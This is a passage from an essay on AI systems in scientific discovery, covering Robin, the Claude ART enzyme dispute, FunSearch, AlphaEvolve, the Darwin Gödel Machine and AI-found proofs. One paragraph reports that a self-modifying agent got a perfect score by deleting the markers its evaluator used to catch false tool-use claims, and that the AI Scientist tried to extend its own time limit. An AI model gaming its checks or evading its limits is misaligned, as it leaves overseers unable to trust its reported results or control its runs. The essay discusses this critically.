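Robin, which the non-profit laboratory FutureHouse introduced in May 2025, produced an apparently new proposal. FutureHouse's researchers chose the disease, dry age-related macular degeneration, which gradually destroys central vision. Robin searched the literature and proposed helping the cells behind the retina clear away debris. It also suggested drugs to try and a way to test them on cultured cells. People did the laboratory work. Robin analysed the data and proposed further drugs, including ripasudil, which doctors in Japan already prescribed for glaucoma. Ripasudil made the cells clear more debris.

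Researchers already knew about the disease, the cells' clearing function and the drug. Robin connected them, much as Harvey connected hearts with pumps. The connection makes sense because the drug acts on a process that fails in the disease, and no rule of pharmacology had excluded that connection. This is a good example of combinational creativity, though tests on cells in a dish cannot show whether the drug helps patients.

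Kosmos, from FutureHouse's commercial offshoot Edison Scientific, followed in November 2025 and does no laboratory work. The user supplies a data set and a goal, and in a run of up to 12 hours Kosmos reads about 1,500 papers and writes tens of thousands of lines of code to analyse the data. Scientists who checked a sample of statements from its reports found about 79 per cent accurate overall, but only about 58 per cent of those that interpreted several findings together. A new idea would be most likely to appear in these interpretive statements, so they most need testing by experiment.

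In *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery*, Zitnik (2026) grants that laboratories have confirmed findings from several such systems, but calls the full loop from hypothesis to experiment to revised hypothesis "still often anecdotal". The loop is hard to close because each biological test is slow and expensive and gives only part of the answer. Adam's ideas were far narrower than those of these systems, but it closed the loop more completely because its builders had confined it to questions its own equipment could test.

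In protein design, the question is almost as narrow as Adam's. *Anthropic Says Claude Designed Protein Binders Validated in Lab Tests* (eWeek, 2026) reports that Claude models, made by the AI company Anthropic, designed minibinders, small proteins that latch onto a chosen target protein, for 14 of 15 targets. In *How Claude is uplifting biomolecular modeling* (2026), Anthropic attributes this to skilful use of existing open-source design programs. Claude could spend up to $10,000 per target on these programs. People chose the targets, and a laboratory test showed whether the proteins bound. The molecules were new, but they belonged to a space that the design programs had already made accessible.

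### An enzyme with repeats beside it

In September 2026 Anthropic announced in *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* that Claude agents had found an enzyme system "with only high-level direction from our scientists". The system occurs in bacteriophages, the viruses that infect bacteria. Its layout resembles CRISPR's, a bacterial defence that stores a series of RNA guides between DNA repeats. Biologists turned CRISPR into a tool for editing genes.

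Constantin (2026), in *Claude found a CRISPR-like enzyme system, and its job is still unknown*, describes a search by AI agents for new systems built around a reverse transcriptase, an enzyme that copies RNA into DNA. Anthropic's scientists set the question and supplied a database of 1.9 billion clusters of related proteins. The search ran for 21.5 hours without human input, in 949 agent sessions. One agent planned and carried out each task, a second reviewed it, and agents opened further tasks as they went. They recovered about 200,000 clusters of the enzyme, scored 3,564 families of possible partner proteins and filed 19 reports for people to read.

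An agent found the announced system during a side investigation. It was reading the raw DNA next to an unusual enzyme when it wrote that it could see a repeating pattern "by eye". It counted the repeats, compared them with known systems, searched the literature and filed a report. Anthropic named the system ART, for array-associated reverse transcriptases. ART consists of the enzyme, a partner gene and an array with 3 to 21 copies of a short repeat, and it has none of the *cas* genes that accompany CRISPR arrays. In the laboratory, Anthropic's scientists found that the array produces a set of distinct short RNAs. They have not shown that the enzyme is active or that it works on those RNAs, and do not know what ART does for the virus.

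Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues contrast this search with ordinary genome-mining software in *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*. Such software sorts sequences by features that people list in advance, so it misses any oddity not on the list. Claude noticed the array by reading the DNA directly. Adam could not have done this, because it could only report observations that bore on a gene–enzyme pair.

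But noticing an unlisted feature doesn't necessarily change the rules of a conceptual space. Yoon and colleagues trace the observation to signals inside the model that respond to repeated DNA. So Claude already had a detector for repeats before the run, much as BACON had a rule for attaching numbers to names, though the detector came from training rather than being written by hand. The brief had also asked for unfamiliar systems, and biologists already knew from CRISPR that repeats beside a gene may matter.

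The ART report combined known ideas. Reverse transcriptases, partner genes and repeat arrays were all familiar, and biologists could describe the new arrangement without a new concept. If ART works in a way that biologists had thought impossible, explaining it may require a transformation, and the credit for that would belong to whoever worked out the mechanism.

### Discoverer or instrument?

Several biologists rejected the word "discovery". The Irish Times (2026) reported in *Did Anthropic's artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* that one of them, Mario Rodríguez Mestre of the University of Copenhagen, said his team had been sharing its research with Claude and that the new finding matched their work. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic's Wet Lab and the Disputed Claude Enzyme Claim* (2026), Mestre first came across the enzymes in 2022, and his team knew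 of the repeats more than a year before the announcement but had not published. He worried that Anthropic had trained later models on what his team told Claude. Anthropic replied that it had not trained Claude on users' transcripts and knew of no earlier publication on ART.

If Mestre's team had the idea first, it was not H-creative in Boden's sense when Claude produced it, regardless of what anyone had published. It could still be P-creative if Claude reached it independently, but not if Claude had learned it from Mestre's conversations. Anthropic's denial bears only on P-creativity, and no public evidence settles that question. Claude's transcripts show an agent noticing repeats in the DNA, but they cannot show why the model was inclined to find them interesting.

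How independently Claude worked is also disputed. Anthropic says that its scientists contributed only the initial prompt and the laboratory work. But according to Bot Mutiny, Anthropic's technical report describes a second phase in which the scientists directed the analysis while Claude wrote and ran the code. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that Claude had found the system "mostly, though not entirely". The claim of autonomy is strong for the initial search, in which an agent noticed the array, but weaker for the work that turned the agent's report into a scientific paper.

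A more general objection is that such systems are instruments. *Biologists Push Back on Anthropic's Claim* (2026) relays an argument from MIT Technology Review that AI companies could present their systems as tools, like microscopes or supercomputers, but instead insist that the systems make the discoveries. One biologist added in a widely shared post that finding an odd cluster of genes and repeats is often the easy part, and that the real discovery is working out what it does.

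Claude chose what to examine, decided that a pattern was unusual and checked whether someone had already described it, and Adam chose its own experiments. A microscope does none of these things, so comparing these systems to one understates what they do. The biologist's point about function is much stronger, and the history of CRISPR supports it. Japanese researchers noticed the repeats in 1987, but about twenty years passed before anyone showed by experiment that they protect bacteria from viruses. Biologists credit the first group with finding the repeats and later groups with explaining and using them. On that precedent, Claude may deserve credit for spotting an array if Mestre's prior claim fails, but nobody has yet discovered the array's function, as later groups did for CRISPR.

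Whether a system counts as a discoverer also has little bearing on which kind of creativity it has. A fully autonomous system could do only exploratory work, while a scientist using a microscope could transform a field. Anthropic describes its aim as a way of working in which agents "collaborate with humans in every step of the process". When people and agents work together this closely, one has to ask who contributed each step.

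### Who set the rules and who changed them

Adam's metabolic model, the form of its hypotheses, its methods for choosing experiments and its statistical test were in place before the run. Adam changed none of these rules, so there was no transformation to credit to anyone. The valued result, 12 newly supported hypotheses, was possible under the original rules.

For the language-model systems, the first question is the hardest to answer. People set the goal and supplied the tools and data, but training determined most of what the model would propose or notice, and no one can list the rules that training produced. The best available substitute for that list is what biologists already accepted as a possible drug treatment or gene system. By that standard, neither Robin's proposal nor the ART report changed R.

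The agents changed course during the search. Robin chose its second set of drugs based on the first results, and the Claude agents opened tasks that nobody had assigned. Where such choices changed how a system searched, rather than just following its existing plan, they were T-transformations made by the agents.

The old methods might have produced the same results. A pharmacologist could have thought of ripasudil. Conventional software would probably have missed the ART array, but Mestre's team says that it found the repeats through its own research. If so, the agents' freedom to pursue a side question sped up the observation but did not make a previously impossible idea possible.

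## FunSearch, AlphaEvolve and self-modifying agents: searching over programs

Adam waited days for yeast to grow before it could judge a hypothesis. When the goal is an algorithm or a mathematical construction, a computer can often judge a candidate in minutes. Google DeepMind built two discovery programs that exploit this, FunSearch in 2023 and AlphaEvolve in 2025. Both search for programs by repeating the same loop:

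1. The system takes some of the best programs so far from a database.
2. It puts them in a prompt, and a language model writes a modified version.
3. An evaluator, which people wrote before the run, executes the new program and scores it.
4. The system stores the program with its score, and high scorers become examples for later rounds.

Language models often propose bad code, but the search soon discards it because it scores poorly. The method therefore works only on problems where candidates can be scored automatically. *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) compares the two systems. FunSearch changes one Python function of 10 to 20 lines and uses millions of samples from a small language model. AlphaEvolve edits files of up to hundreds of lines in any programming language, can spend hours evaluating one candidate, and needs only thousands of samples from stronger models.

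### A cap set of 512

FunSearch's best-known result concerns cap sets. A cap set is a collection of vectors with entries 0, 1 or 2 in which no three different vectors add up to zero, when they are added entry by entry and 3 counts as 0. The largest possible size depends on the vectors' length, or dimension, and mathematicians know it exactly only up to dimension 6, where it is 112. In dimension 8, which has 3⁸ = 6,561 vectors, the record before FunSearch was 496, according to *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity* (2024). FunSearch found a cap set of 512.

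People wrote most of the program that built the set of vectors, and the search supplied only the priority function, which gives each vector a number. *Generative Modeling for Mathematical Discovery* (2025) describes the skeleton that people wrote. One function starts with an empty set and adds vectors in order of priority, skipping any that would complete a forbidden triple. Another returns the size of the finished set, which is the score.

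The order in which the program considers vectors greatly affects the size of the cap set. Suppose every vector has the same priority and the program takes them in counting order, starting from 00000000. It accepts every vector made only of 0s and 1s. It rejects any vector containing a 2, because changing all its 2s to 0s gives one accepted vector, changing them to 1s gives another, and the three add up to zero. The result is a cap set of 2⁸ = 256 vectors. With the same skeleton, FunSearch's priority function produced a cap set of 512.

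The skeleton could produce the 512-vector cap set before the run. It needed only a priority function that ranked those vectors first, since no three of them lie on a line. FunSearch's search was therefore exploratory in Boden's sense, but the space was far too large for blind search. *X-evolve* (2025) puts the number of ways to choose 512 vectors in dimension 8 at about 10⁷⁷⁹.

The language model helped narrow this search, although it had no special training in mathematics. FunSearch's developers also looked for admissible sets, which mathematicians use to build cap sets in very high dimensions. *Artificial intelligence and inherent mathematical difficulty* (2024) reports that they could not find the same admissible sets with a logic solver, random mutation or a different language model.

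The developers also changed the search space. As *AI Finds A Way* (2026) recounts, they studied FunSearch's programs, noticed symmetries in the solutions, and restricted the search to sets with those symmetries. They soon found much larger admissible sets. This changed the rules for which sets belonged to the space, but people made the change, and it removed possibilities instead of adding any.

### What became of the cap-set records

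The record in dimension 8 was still 512 in November 2026. *Large caps in F₃⁹ and F₃¹¹* (Holden, 2026) showed how to derive FunSearch's set from a classical cap set of 112 vectors in dimension 6. Sixteen of those vectors have zeros in two particular positions. Holden's method replaces the two positions with four and copies the vectors in a pattern that gives 4 × (112 + 16) = 512. The same method turns a known cap set of 236 vectors in dimension 7 into one of 1,104 in dimension 9, where the record had been 1,082. Holden, who used an AI coding assistant for some of the work, supplied a general construction that was not explicit in FunSearch's output.

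Mathematicians also study how fast the largest cap sets grow with dimension. Their size in dimension d is roughly cᵈ for large d, but the exact value of c is unknown. FunSearch's admissible sets raised the lower bound on c from 2.2180 to 2.2202. *X-evolve*, which also evolves programs with language models, reached 2.2203 by searching for longer admissible sets. In November 2026, *A Constructive Lower Bound for the Growth Constant of Ternary Cap Sets* (Lu, 2026) raised the bound to 2.2292. The best upper bound is about 2.7551.

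Earlier constructions assembled large cap sets from smaller blocks that were themselves free of forbidden triples. Lu used FunSearch's set of 512 as an ingredient but dropped that requirement, allowing forbidden triples inside the blocks and using a system of colours to keep them out of the finished set. This is a better candidate for an R-transformation than anything FunSearch did, because it allowed constructions that the old requirement excluded. The gain over FunSearch's bound is about four times FunSearch's own gain. However, the finished objects are still ordinary cap sets, so only the space of constructions changed.

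### Forty-eight multiplications

The textbook way to multiply two 4×4 matrices takes 64 multiplications of individual entries. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to multiply 2×2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight. A 4×4 matrix is a 2×2 arrangement of 2×2 blocks, so using Strassen's method twice takes 7 × 7 = 49. AlphaEvolve found a method that takes 48 when the entries are complex numbers. When a program repeatedly splits large n×n matrices into blocks, the work grows as n^2.7925 with this method instead of n^2.8074 with Strassen's.

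Repeated splitting is essential to the claim. *About That 4x4 Matrix Multiplication Result* points out that Shmuel Winograd's method of 1968 also uses 48 multiplications. It relies on the identity

x₁y₁ + x₂y₂ = (x₁ + y₂)(x₂ + y₁) − x₁x₂ − y₂y₁

The last two products each involve only one of the matrices, so a program can calculate them once and reuse them. But the identity requires x₂y₂ to equal y₂x₂, which is true for numbers but not in general for matrices, so Winograd's method does not work on blocks. Novikov and colleagues exclude such methods in a footnote. Even with those methods excluded, AlphaEvolve's result may not be H-creative, because *A non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4×4 matrices using 48 non-complex multiplications* (Dumas, Pernet and Sedoglavic, 2025) mentions an earlier announcement of a similar result.

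Novikov and colleagues gave the search its mathematical formulation, starting program and score. In the formulation, a method of this kind corresponds to writing a certain three-dimensional table of numbers, a tensor, as a sum of simpler tables, and the number of terms in the sum is the number of multiplications. The starting program was a standard one that begins with random numbers and adjusts them until the sum comes close to the tensor. The score was the fewest terms reached and the share of random starts that reached it. The evaluator rounded entries to whole or half numbers to make sure that a method was exact, and the prompt asked for solutions close to such numbers. The lines of code that AlphaEvolve replaced already used complex numbers, so AlphaEvolve did not introduce them.

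AlphaEvolve then made 15 successive changes. It used smaller starting values, added random noise, and added penalties for large numbers and for entries far from whole or half numbers. It also sometimes replaced entries at random to encourage exploration. The improved program found the method with 48 multiplications. Most of these changes are familiar techniques in machine learning, so the new program was largely an unfamiliar combination of them.

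There were two searches, one inside the other. The inner program searched for ways to write the tensor as a sum, while AlphaEvolve explored possible versions of that program. AlphaEvolve changed how the inner program searched but not which sums were valid, so this was a T-transformation of the inner search. AlphaEvolve can also evolve the instructions in its prompts, which would be a modest change to its own method.

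The record for multiplying two 4×4 matrices was still 48 multiplications in late 2026. Epoch AI's *The Rank of the 4×4 Matrix-Multiplication Tensor* lists finding a lower number as an open problem, with the caveat that more computing power might solve it without any new insight. Dumas, Pernet and Sedoglavic found a change of coordinates that turns AlphaEvolve's method, which needed complex numbers, into one that uses only ordinary fractions.

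Researchers have since concentrated on reducing the additions and other operations that accompany the 48 multiplications. Dumas, Pernet and colleagues (2026), in *Fast matrix multiplication via recursive ⟨4×4×4:48⟩ algorithms into practice*, cut these from 315 to 204. In the best variants they list, the leading term of the operation count is 5⅔ × n^2.7925 for the new method and 5 × n^2.8074 for Strassen's. By these terms alone, the new method takes fewer operations only when the matrices have more than about 4,500 rows.

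Novikov and colleagues also tried AlphaEvolve on more than 50 mathematical problems. It matched the best known construction in about 75 per cent of cases and improved on it in about 20 per cent. *Improving the matrix multiplication exponent with modern optimization and AlphaEvolve* (2026) used it in much the same way, to rewrite an optimisation program whose output is a bound on how fast the work of multiplying very large matrices must grow. Each candidate ran for about five hours, and a separate program checked the final bound in exact arithmetic.

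### When every algorithm is already in the space

Google Cloud's *Overview of AlphaEvolve* describes the system as searching the space of all possible algorithms. The description is correct, but it makes C equal to U, because a general programming language such as Python can express any algorithm. Every result then counts as exploration, even a program that founded a new branch of mathematics.

The skeleton narrows the space in principle, but not always in practice. FunSearch could change only one short function, but that function could have produced every cap set that cannot be enlarged. For AlphaEvolve, the concepts in the starting program are more useful. *On Creativity and Open-Endedness* (Soros, Adams and colleagues, 2024) reviews a similar proposal from artificial life, the field that tries to recreate features of living systems. Wolfgang Banzhaf and colleagues distinguish a model,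 which describes how a system behaves, from a meta-model, which contains the concepts used in that description. Some novelties need only the existing model, some need a new model built from the same concepts, and the most radical need new concepts. Tim Taylor suggested judging all of them against the model and meta-model at the start of the run.

The starting program for matrix multiplication had initial values, a measure of error and a rule for reducing that error. AlphaEvolve altered all three, but its final program still works by reducing an error step by step. The final program is therefore a new model built mostly from old concepts. If AlphaEvolve had replaced gradual adjustment with a method derived from the symmetries of the matrix multiplication tensor, it would have needed concepts that the starting program lacked.

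People could still disagree about whether random noise, for example, is a new concept. The language model also complicates the comparison, because it had learned about noise and penalties in training. If everything in its training data belongs to the initial meta-model, hardly anything it writes can be conceptually new. The starting program is a better baseline for judging changes to the search, since anyone can read it before the run. Judging whether an idea is new to mathematics requires comparing it with what mathematicians already knew.

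### The Darwin Gödel Machine

AlphaEvolve has slightly improved the technology it depends on. Gemini models write its candidate programs, and Google Cloud reports that AlphaEvolve made an important piece of Gemini's code 23 per cent faster, which cut Gemini's training time by 1 per cent. But AlphaEvolve did not rewrite its own loop in this work.

The Darwin Gödel Machine (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) goes further, because its agents rewrite their own code. The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber had proposed a "Gödel machine" that would change itself only after proving that the change would help. Such proofs are impossible in practice for most changes, so the Darwin Gödel Machine tests each change on programming tasks instead.

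The system starts with one agent, a language model with two tools, one for running commands and one for viewing and editing files. In each round, the system picks a parent from an archive, favouring agents that score well and have few offspring. The parent studies the record of its performance, proposes an improvement and edits its own code to produce a child. The child enters the archive if it can still edit code, even if it scores worse than its parent. Keeping weaker agents let the system recover from bad changes, and the line of agents leading to the best one includes two drops in performance.

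The first agent solved 20 per cent of the problems in a sample of SWE-bench, a test based on real software projects. After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50 per cent. On Polyglot, which uses several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent. The evolved agents could view selected lines of a file and replace short passages, whereas the first agent always handled whole files. They also made several attempts at a problem and had a language model choose the best one.

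These changes carried over to another benchmark and another language model. The agent that evolved on SWE-bench scored 28.9 per cent on Polyglot, which it had never encountered. When Zhang and colleagues replaced the language model with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the first agent solved 19 per cent of the SWE-bench sample and the evolved agent solved 59.5 per cent.

Zhang and colleagues also ran the comparison that Lenat never reported for EURISKO. In one version of the experiment, the original agent made all the changes, so improved agents never modified their successors. The scores rose at first but soon levelled off. The improvements therefore seem to have made the agents better at improving agents as well as at ordinary programming. The evidence is limited, because a run on SWE-bench took about two weeks and the scores came from at most 200 of its tasks.

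Rewriting one's own code under a fixed score is a T-transformation in this case because it changed how the agents looked for solutions. The test's standard for a correct solution stayed the same, and the first agent could already write any Python program. The agents made the changes themselves, but they could not change the language model, the tests, or the rules for keeping agents and choosing parents.

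Other systems leave less of the method fixed. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), Gödel Agent and Hyperagents can also edit the procedure they use to modify themselves. TTT-Discover, which *New Bounds for Zarankiewicz Numbers via Reinforced LLM Evolutionary Search* (2026) contrasts with AlphaEvolve, adapts the language model's weights to the problem. Both kinds of change give a system more control over T, but neither by itself gives it new rules for what counts as a solution.

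### The AI Scientist

The Tokyo company Sakana AI introduced the AI Scientist in 2024 to automate whole machine learning research projects. It proposes an idea, writes and runs code for experiments, and writes a paper about the results, for about $15 per paper. A language model then reviews the paper using a conference's guidelines. In the first version, people supplied a template with working code for each research area, so the system mostly proposed changes to experiments that already ran.

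Joeran Beel and colleagues independently tested the first version in 2025 and found that coding errors caused 42 per cent of its experiments to fail and that it sometimes presented well-known techniques as new. It checked for novelty largely through keyword searches of the literature, which do not reliably show whether an idea is H-creative.

A second version no longer needed the templates. In 2025 Sakana AI submitted three papers generated by this version to a workshop at a leading machine-learning conference, with the organisers' agreement. One scored high enough for acceptance, and the company withdrew it as planned. That paper reported that a proposed way of training neural networks did not help. Sakana AI judged that none of the three would have met the main conference's standard.

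The AI Scientist had more freedom than AlphaEvolve because it chose its own questions. A negative result can be useful, and passing review shows the system could produce acceptable routine research. But the accepted paper used existing concepts and methods to test an idea within an established field. The largest change to the rules came when Sakana AI removed the templates between versions.

### Can a program improve its own standard?

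In program search, the score affects the result more than the instructions do. For one problem in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), researchers asked AlphaEvolve for a construction that worked for every whole number n, but scored it only when n was a perfect square. It found the best construction for perfect squares, sometimes with a program that didn't identify the underlying principle. Similarly, *Bruhat intervals that are large hypercubes* (2026) reports that programs FunSearch develops for particular cases of a problem tend not to work well on others. A person can notice that a score doesn't measure what they want and change it, but nothing rewarded these systems for doing so.

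AlphaEvolve did usefully change one standard, the measure of error inside the matrix program, which is that program's E. The original measured only the distance from the tensor, whereas the new version also penalised entries far from integers or half-integers. But AlphaEvolve could detect that the change was useful only because the outer scoring rule, which counted multiplications, stayed the same.

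Designers can also improve the standard a system uses to choose parents. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which selects agents by the productivity of their whole line of descendants instead of by their own scores alone. This may favour an agent that is mediocre at programming but has excellent descendants. The machine's designers introduced this standard, rather than the system inventing it during a run.

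Some programs have interfered with their own evaluation or limits, with less helpful results. Zhang and colleagues also used the Darwin Gödel Machine to reduce cases in which an agent falsely claimed to have used a tool. Sakana AI, which took part in the project, reported that one agent got a perfect score by removing the markers that the evaluator used to detect such claims. The AI Scientist once tried to extend a time limit instead of making its code faster. Zhang and colleagues suggest including an unmodifiable part that could evaluate the rest of the system and halt it, a remedy like the one Lenat used in EURISKO.

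None of these systems usefully changed the final standard by which people judged it. This is hard in general because a program that replaces its standard needs some way to tell whether the new one is better. Almost any new standard can pass when judged by its own criteria, and if the program uses a higher standard instead, that one has stayed fixed. People face the same problem, but they can draw on other goals, experience and criticism from colleagues.

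### Answers to the four questions

| System | Rules before the run | What changed | Who changed it | Valued result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FunSearch | Skeleton; size of the cap set as the score | Priority function; later, a restriction to symmetric sets | The search made the first change, its developers the second | Cap set of 512; higher growth bound |
| AlphaEvolve, on 4×4 matrices | Tensor formulation; starting program; number of multiplications as the main score | The inner program's method and measure of error | AlphaEvolve | Method with 48 multiplications |
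| Darwin Gödel Machine | Language model; first agent; tests; rules for choosing parents | Tools and ways of working | The agents | Better scores on programming tests |
| AI Scientist | Language model; code templates in the first version; reviewing guidelines | Removal of the templates between versions | Sakana AI | One paper that passed workshop review |

FunSearch's result was possible under the old rules, because its skeleton already allowed the 512-element set. AlphaEvolve's starting program could also, in principle, have found the method with 48 multiplications, which was among the sums it was searching, but changing T made that method much easier to find. For the Darwin Gödel Machine, the experiment in which only the original agent made changes gives direct evidence that the new methods mattered. AlphaEvolve and the Darwin Gödel Machine therefore achieved useful T-transformations, but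 none of the four systems made an R-transformation on its own.

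## Proofs found by general AI models in 2025 and 2026

AlphaEvolve can build on a program that is slightly better than the last one, but a proof checker usually gives an incomplete proof no credit. General AI models, which companies train for many kinds of task, still became good at proofs very quickly. In July 2025, experimental models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. By 2026 such models were answering questions that no mathematician had answered. De Toffoli and Duede's *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* begins its list of such results in May 2026, when an AI disproved a conjecture of Paul Erdős that had been open for 80 years.

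Judging whether such a proof transformed a conceptual space requires knowing what the space contained beforehand. Most of the proofs exist in Lean, a proof checker that accepts a theorem only if every step follows from its axioms. *GCY's audit of Anthropic's claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (Go Check Yourself, 2026) found that one of them relies on only three axioms, all standard in Lean. If the space were everything that follows from those axioms, every correct proof would count as exploration, just as AlphaEvolve's results do if the space is all algorithms. A better baseline is the set of concepts and methods that specialists had for the problem before the run. Nobody has written these out, so the verdict depends on specialists who have read the proofs.

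### Navier–Stokes: a known strategy taken further

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. Mathematicians had not settled whether a smooth flow can blow up, meaning its speeds become infinite after a finite time. On 8 September 2026 OpenAI announced an AI-generated proof that it can, if a smooth outside force acts on the fluid.

At almost the same time, the mathematicians Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, and Tristan Buckmaster released proofs of blowup for three simpler fluid equations. AI had helped them heavily. The mathematician Terence Tao (2026), in *Finite time blowup with smooth forcing term for the incompressible porous medium*, credits the basic strategy to Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. Write the equation as N(u) = f, where u is the flow and f is the force. The construction then goes in stages:

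1. Start with a smooth flow u and the force f that produces it.
2. Add a small ripple v, with a much shorter wavelength, for which N(u + v) − N(u) is close to zero. The force then needs hardly any change.
3. Let the existing flow amplify the ripple exponentially, so that it takes over just before the blowup time.
4. Treat the combined flow as the new u and add a finer ripple.

A simplified calculation shows how the flow can become singular while the force stays smooth. In it, the ripple at stage k is sin(10ᵏx)/2ᵏ, and the change in the force has the same wavelength but a height of 10^(−k²). The ripple's height shrinks at each stage, but its steepest slope is 5ᵏ, which grows without limit. Differentiating the change in the force m times multiplies its size by 10^(mk), giving 10^(mk − k²), which is tiny once k is well above m. The sum of all the changes to the force is therefore smooth.

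Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa had already handled one of the three equations. Alpöge and Buckmaster found a variant of their method that also worked for the other two, and Tao thought it very likely to extend to Navier–Stokes. In a Mastodon post, Tao (2026) described Alpöge and Buckmaster's achievement as pushing a major existing approach further. Earlier work on similar equations had needed forces that were not completely smooth.

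De Toffoli and Duede (2026) note in *After Math* that OpenAI's announcement started a debate over credit. The question of who supplied the method matters here. Live Science reported in *"Why would you ruin your career?"* (2026) that Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing of his unpublished work with Alpöge, and that OpenAI denies seeing that work. If Buckmaster is right, OpenAI's model started with an idea about which method would succeed. If he is wrong, the model may have reached the proof on its own, but Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa had already published their strategy.

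In November Alpöge and Buckmaster removed the outside force, again with heavy use of AI. With Matei Coiculescu they did the same for the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without viscosity. Tao (2026) writes in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that the Navier–Stokes proof follows "one of the expected paths to this result". A computer first builds an approximate flow that repeats its own shape at smaller and smaller scales. The mathematicians then prove that an exact solution lies close to it.

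Researchers had been attempting both parts for some time. In September Tao (2026) called the search for such a flow the more "mainstream" approach and discussed a promising candidate for the Euler equations, which another group had found with a neural network. That group had not rigorously proved that its candidate was stable, and Tao warned that doing so might take enormous effort. About ten weeks later, Alpöge and Buckmaster used AI tools to complete this kind of programme for Navier–Stokes. In Wiggins's terms, both their forced and unforced results came from improvements that people and models made together to T, the method of search.

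### Aaronson–Ambainis: old concepts in a new combination

Suppose a computer must answer a yes-or-no question about a long string of bits, and we count only how often it looks at the string. An ordinary computer reads one bit per look, while a quantum computer can spread a look over many positions. If the string has a hidden repeating pattern, the quantum computer may need exponentially fewer looks. Scott Aaronson and Andris Ambainis conjectured a statement about polynomials that rules out such a reduction on most random strings. Swayne (2026) points out in *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups* that the theorem limits only the number of looks, not the total computing time.

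*A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026), from the startup Physical Superintelligence (PSI), announced the proof on 6 November. PSI's research system ran a non-public Anthropic model and had a complete proof on the third day.

The connection with polynomials dates from 1998. After T looks, the probability that a quantum computer answers yes is a polynomial in the bits, of degree at most 2T. The influence of a bit is the squared change in the polynomial when that bit flips, averaged over all strings. PSI gives this example:

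f(x) = 0.1 + 0.5x₄ + 0.2x₁x₂ + 0.1x₃

Flipping x₄ always changes f by 0.5, so x₄ has an influence of 0.25. Flipping x₁ changes f by 0.2, but only when x₂ is 1, so x₁ has an influence of 0.04 × ½ = 0.02. The same is true of x₂, and x₃ has an influence of 0.01.

The theorem applies to any polynomial of degree d whose inputs are bits and whose values stay between 0 and 1. However many bits there are, at least one must have an influence no smaller than a fixed power of v/d, where v is the polynomial's variance. Aaronson (2026) explains in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)* that an ordinary computer can therefore simulate the quantum one. The ordinary computer reads an influential bit, then an influential bit of the polynomial that remains, and so on until the polynomial is nearly constant.

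Four specialists rewrote the proof for their colleagues in *Proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis Conjecture* (Blanc, Docter and colleagues, 2026). They organise it around four main steps and connect each to earlier work. The proof uses certificates, which are sets of bits that settle a function's value whatever the other bits are. Shachar Lovett and Jiapeng Zhang had already studied a weighted version, the fractional certificate, in their work on the same conjecture. The main new inequality relates certificates to influence, and the conjecture follows from it. To prove the inequality, Blanc and colleagues start from a lemma about opposite corners of the cube of all inputs. They compare this lemma with one that David Reimer used to prove a conjecture in probability.

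The same four specialists told PSI that the proof "draws on and extends several lines of work" and brings everything together "in a rather magical way". They were well placed to judge, since in August they had proved the conjecture's prediction for a restricted class of quantum algorithms. Aaronson thinks people would very likely have found a proof given some more years.

By these accounts, the proof is an impressive example of combinational creativity. The system proved new lemmas, but it stated them using concepts specialists already had, so R did not change. Aaronson does not know how much PSI's research system contributed and how much came from the model inside it, so it is partly unclear which should get credit for the combination.

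### Invariant subspaces: removing a condition

An operator moves the vectors in a space while respecting addition and scaling. In a complex space with finitely many dimensions, every operator keeps at least one line in place, though it may stretch or turn the vectors within that line. A Hilbert space has lengths and angles and can have infinitely many dimensions. Mathematicians wanted to know whether every bounded operator on a Hilbert space keeps some closed subspace in place, other than zero and the whole space. Anthropic published a five-page paper on 2 December 2026, signed by Claude, describing an operator that keeps no such subspace in place.

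Such an operator was already a familiar kind of idea, since Per Enflo and Charles Read had built examples in the 1980s for Banach spaces, which have lengths but need not have angles. But several specialists had tried to prove that no such operator exists on a Hilbert space. *¿Ha resuelto una inteligencia artificial el problema del subespacio invariante?* (Matemáticas y sus fronteras, 2026) recounts that Carl Cowen and Eva Gallardo announced a proof in 2013 and withdrew it after others found a gap. Enflo claimed in 2023 that every operator on a Hilbert space has such a subspace.

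Claude's operator is the limit of a sequence built from nilpotent blocks. An operator is nilpotent if applying it enough times sends everything to zero. For example, the rule (a, b, c) → (0, a, b) gives (0, 0, 0) after three steps. Each operator in the sequence extends a nilpotent operator on a finite-dimensional space, so it preserves that space, meaning it maps the space into itself. Later operators no longer preserve the spaces that earlier ones did, and the proof shows that the limit preserves none.

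An important ingredient of the proof was another AI model's construction, from an October result by OpenAI. Claude read it on 5 November, nine days before it had the proof. The OpenAI result concerned hyperinvariant subspaces, which are mapped into themselves by every operator that commutes with the given one. An operator can lack these and still have ordinary invariant subspaces.

OpenAI's construction kept its blocks apart with projections that commute with the operator. A few lines of algebra show why that could not work for the harder problem. Let P be a projection onto a subspace, so that Px = x for every x in it. If P commutes with the operator T, then

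Tx = TPx = PTx

so Tx is in the subspace as well. Each such projection therefore gives T an invariant subspace. Claude removed the commuting projections and instead coupled copies of the same block through small perturbations.

Claude's step resembles Kekulé's move from string to ring, because it drops one constraint and keeps most of the surrounding theory. If the conceptual space consists of constructions with commuting projections, Claude made an R-transformation and produced a result that the old rule had excluded. But the rule belonged to a single construction about a month old, and there is no sign that specialists treated it as a rule of their field. Boden would probably call such a change a tweak. Cătălin Badea has published a walkthrough of the coupled blocks, so mathematicians can now study the step closely.

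### The Riemann hypothesis: a proof without a reading

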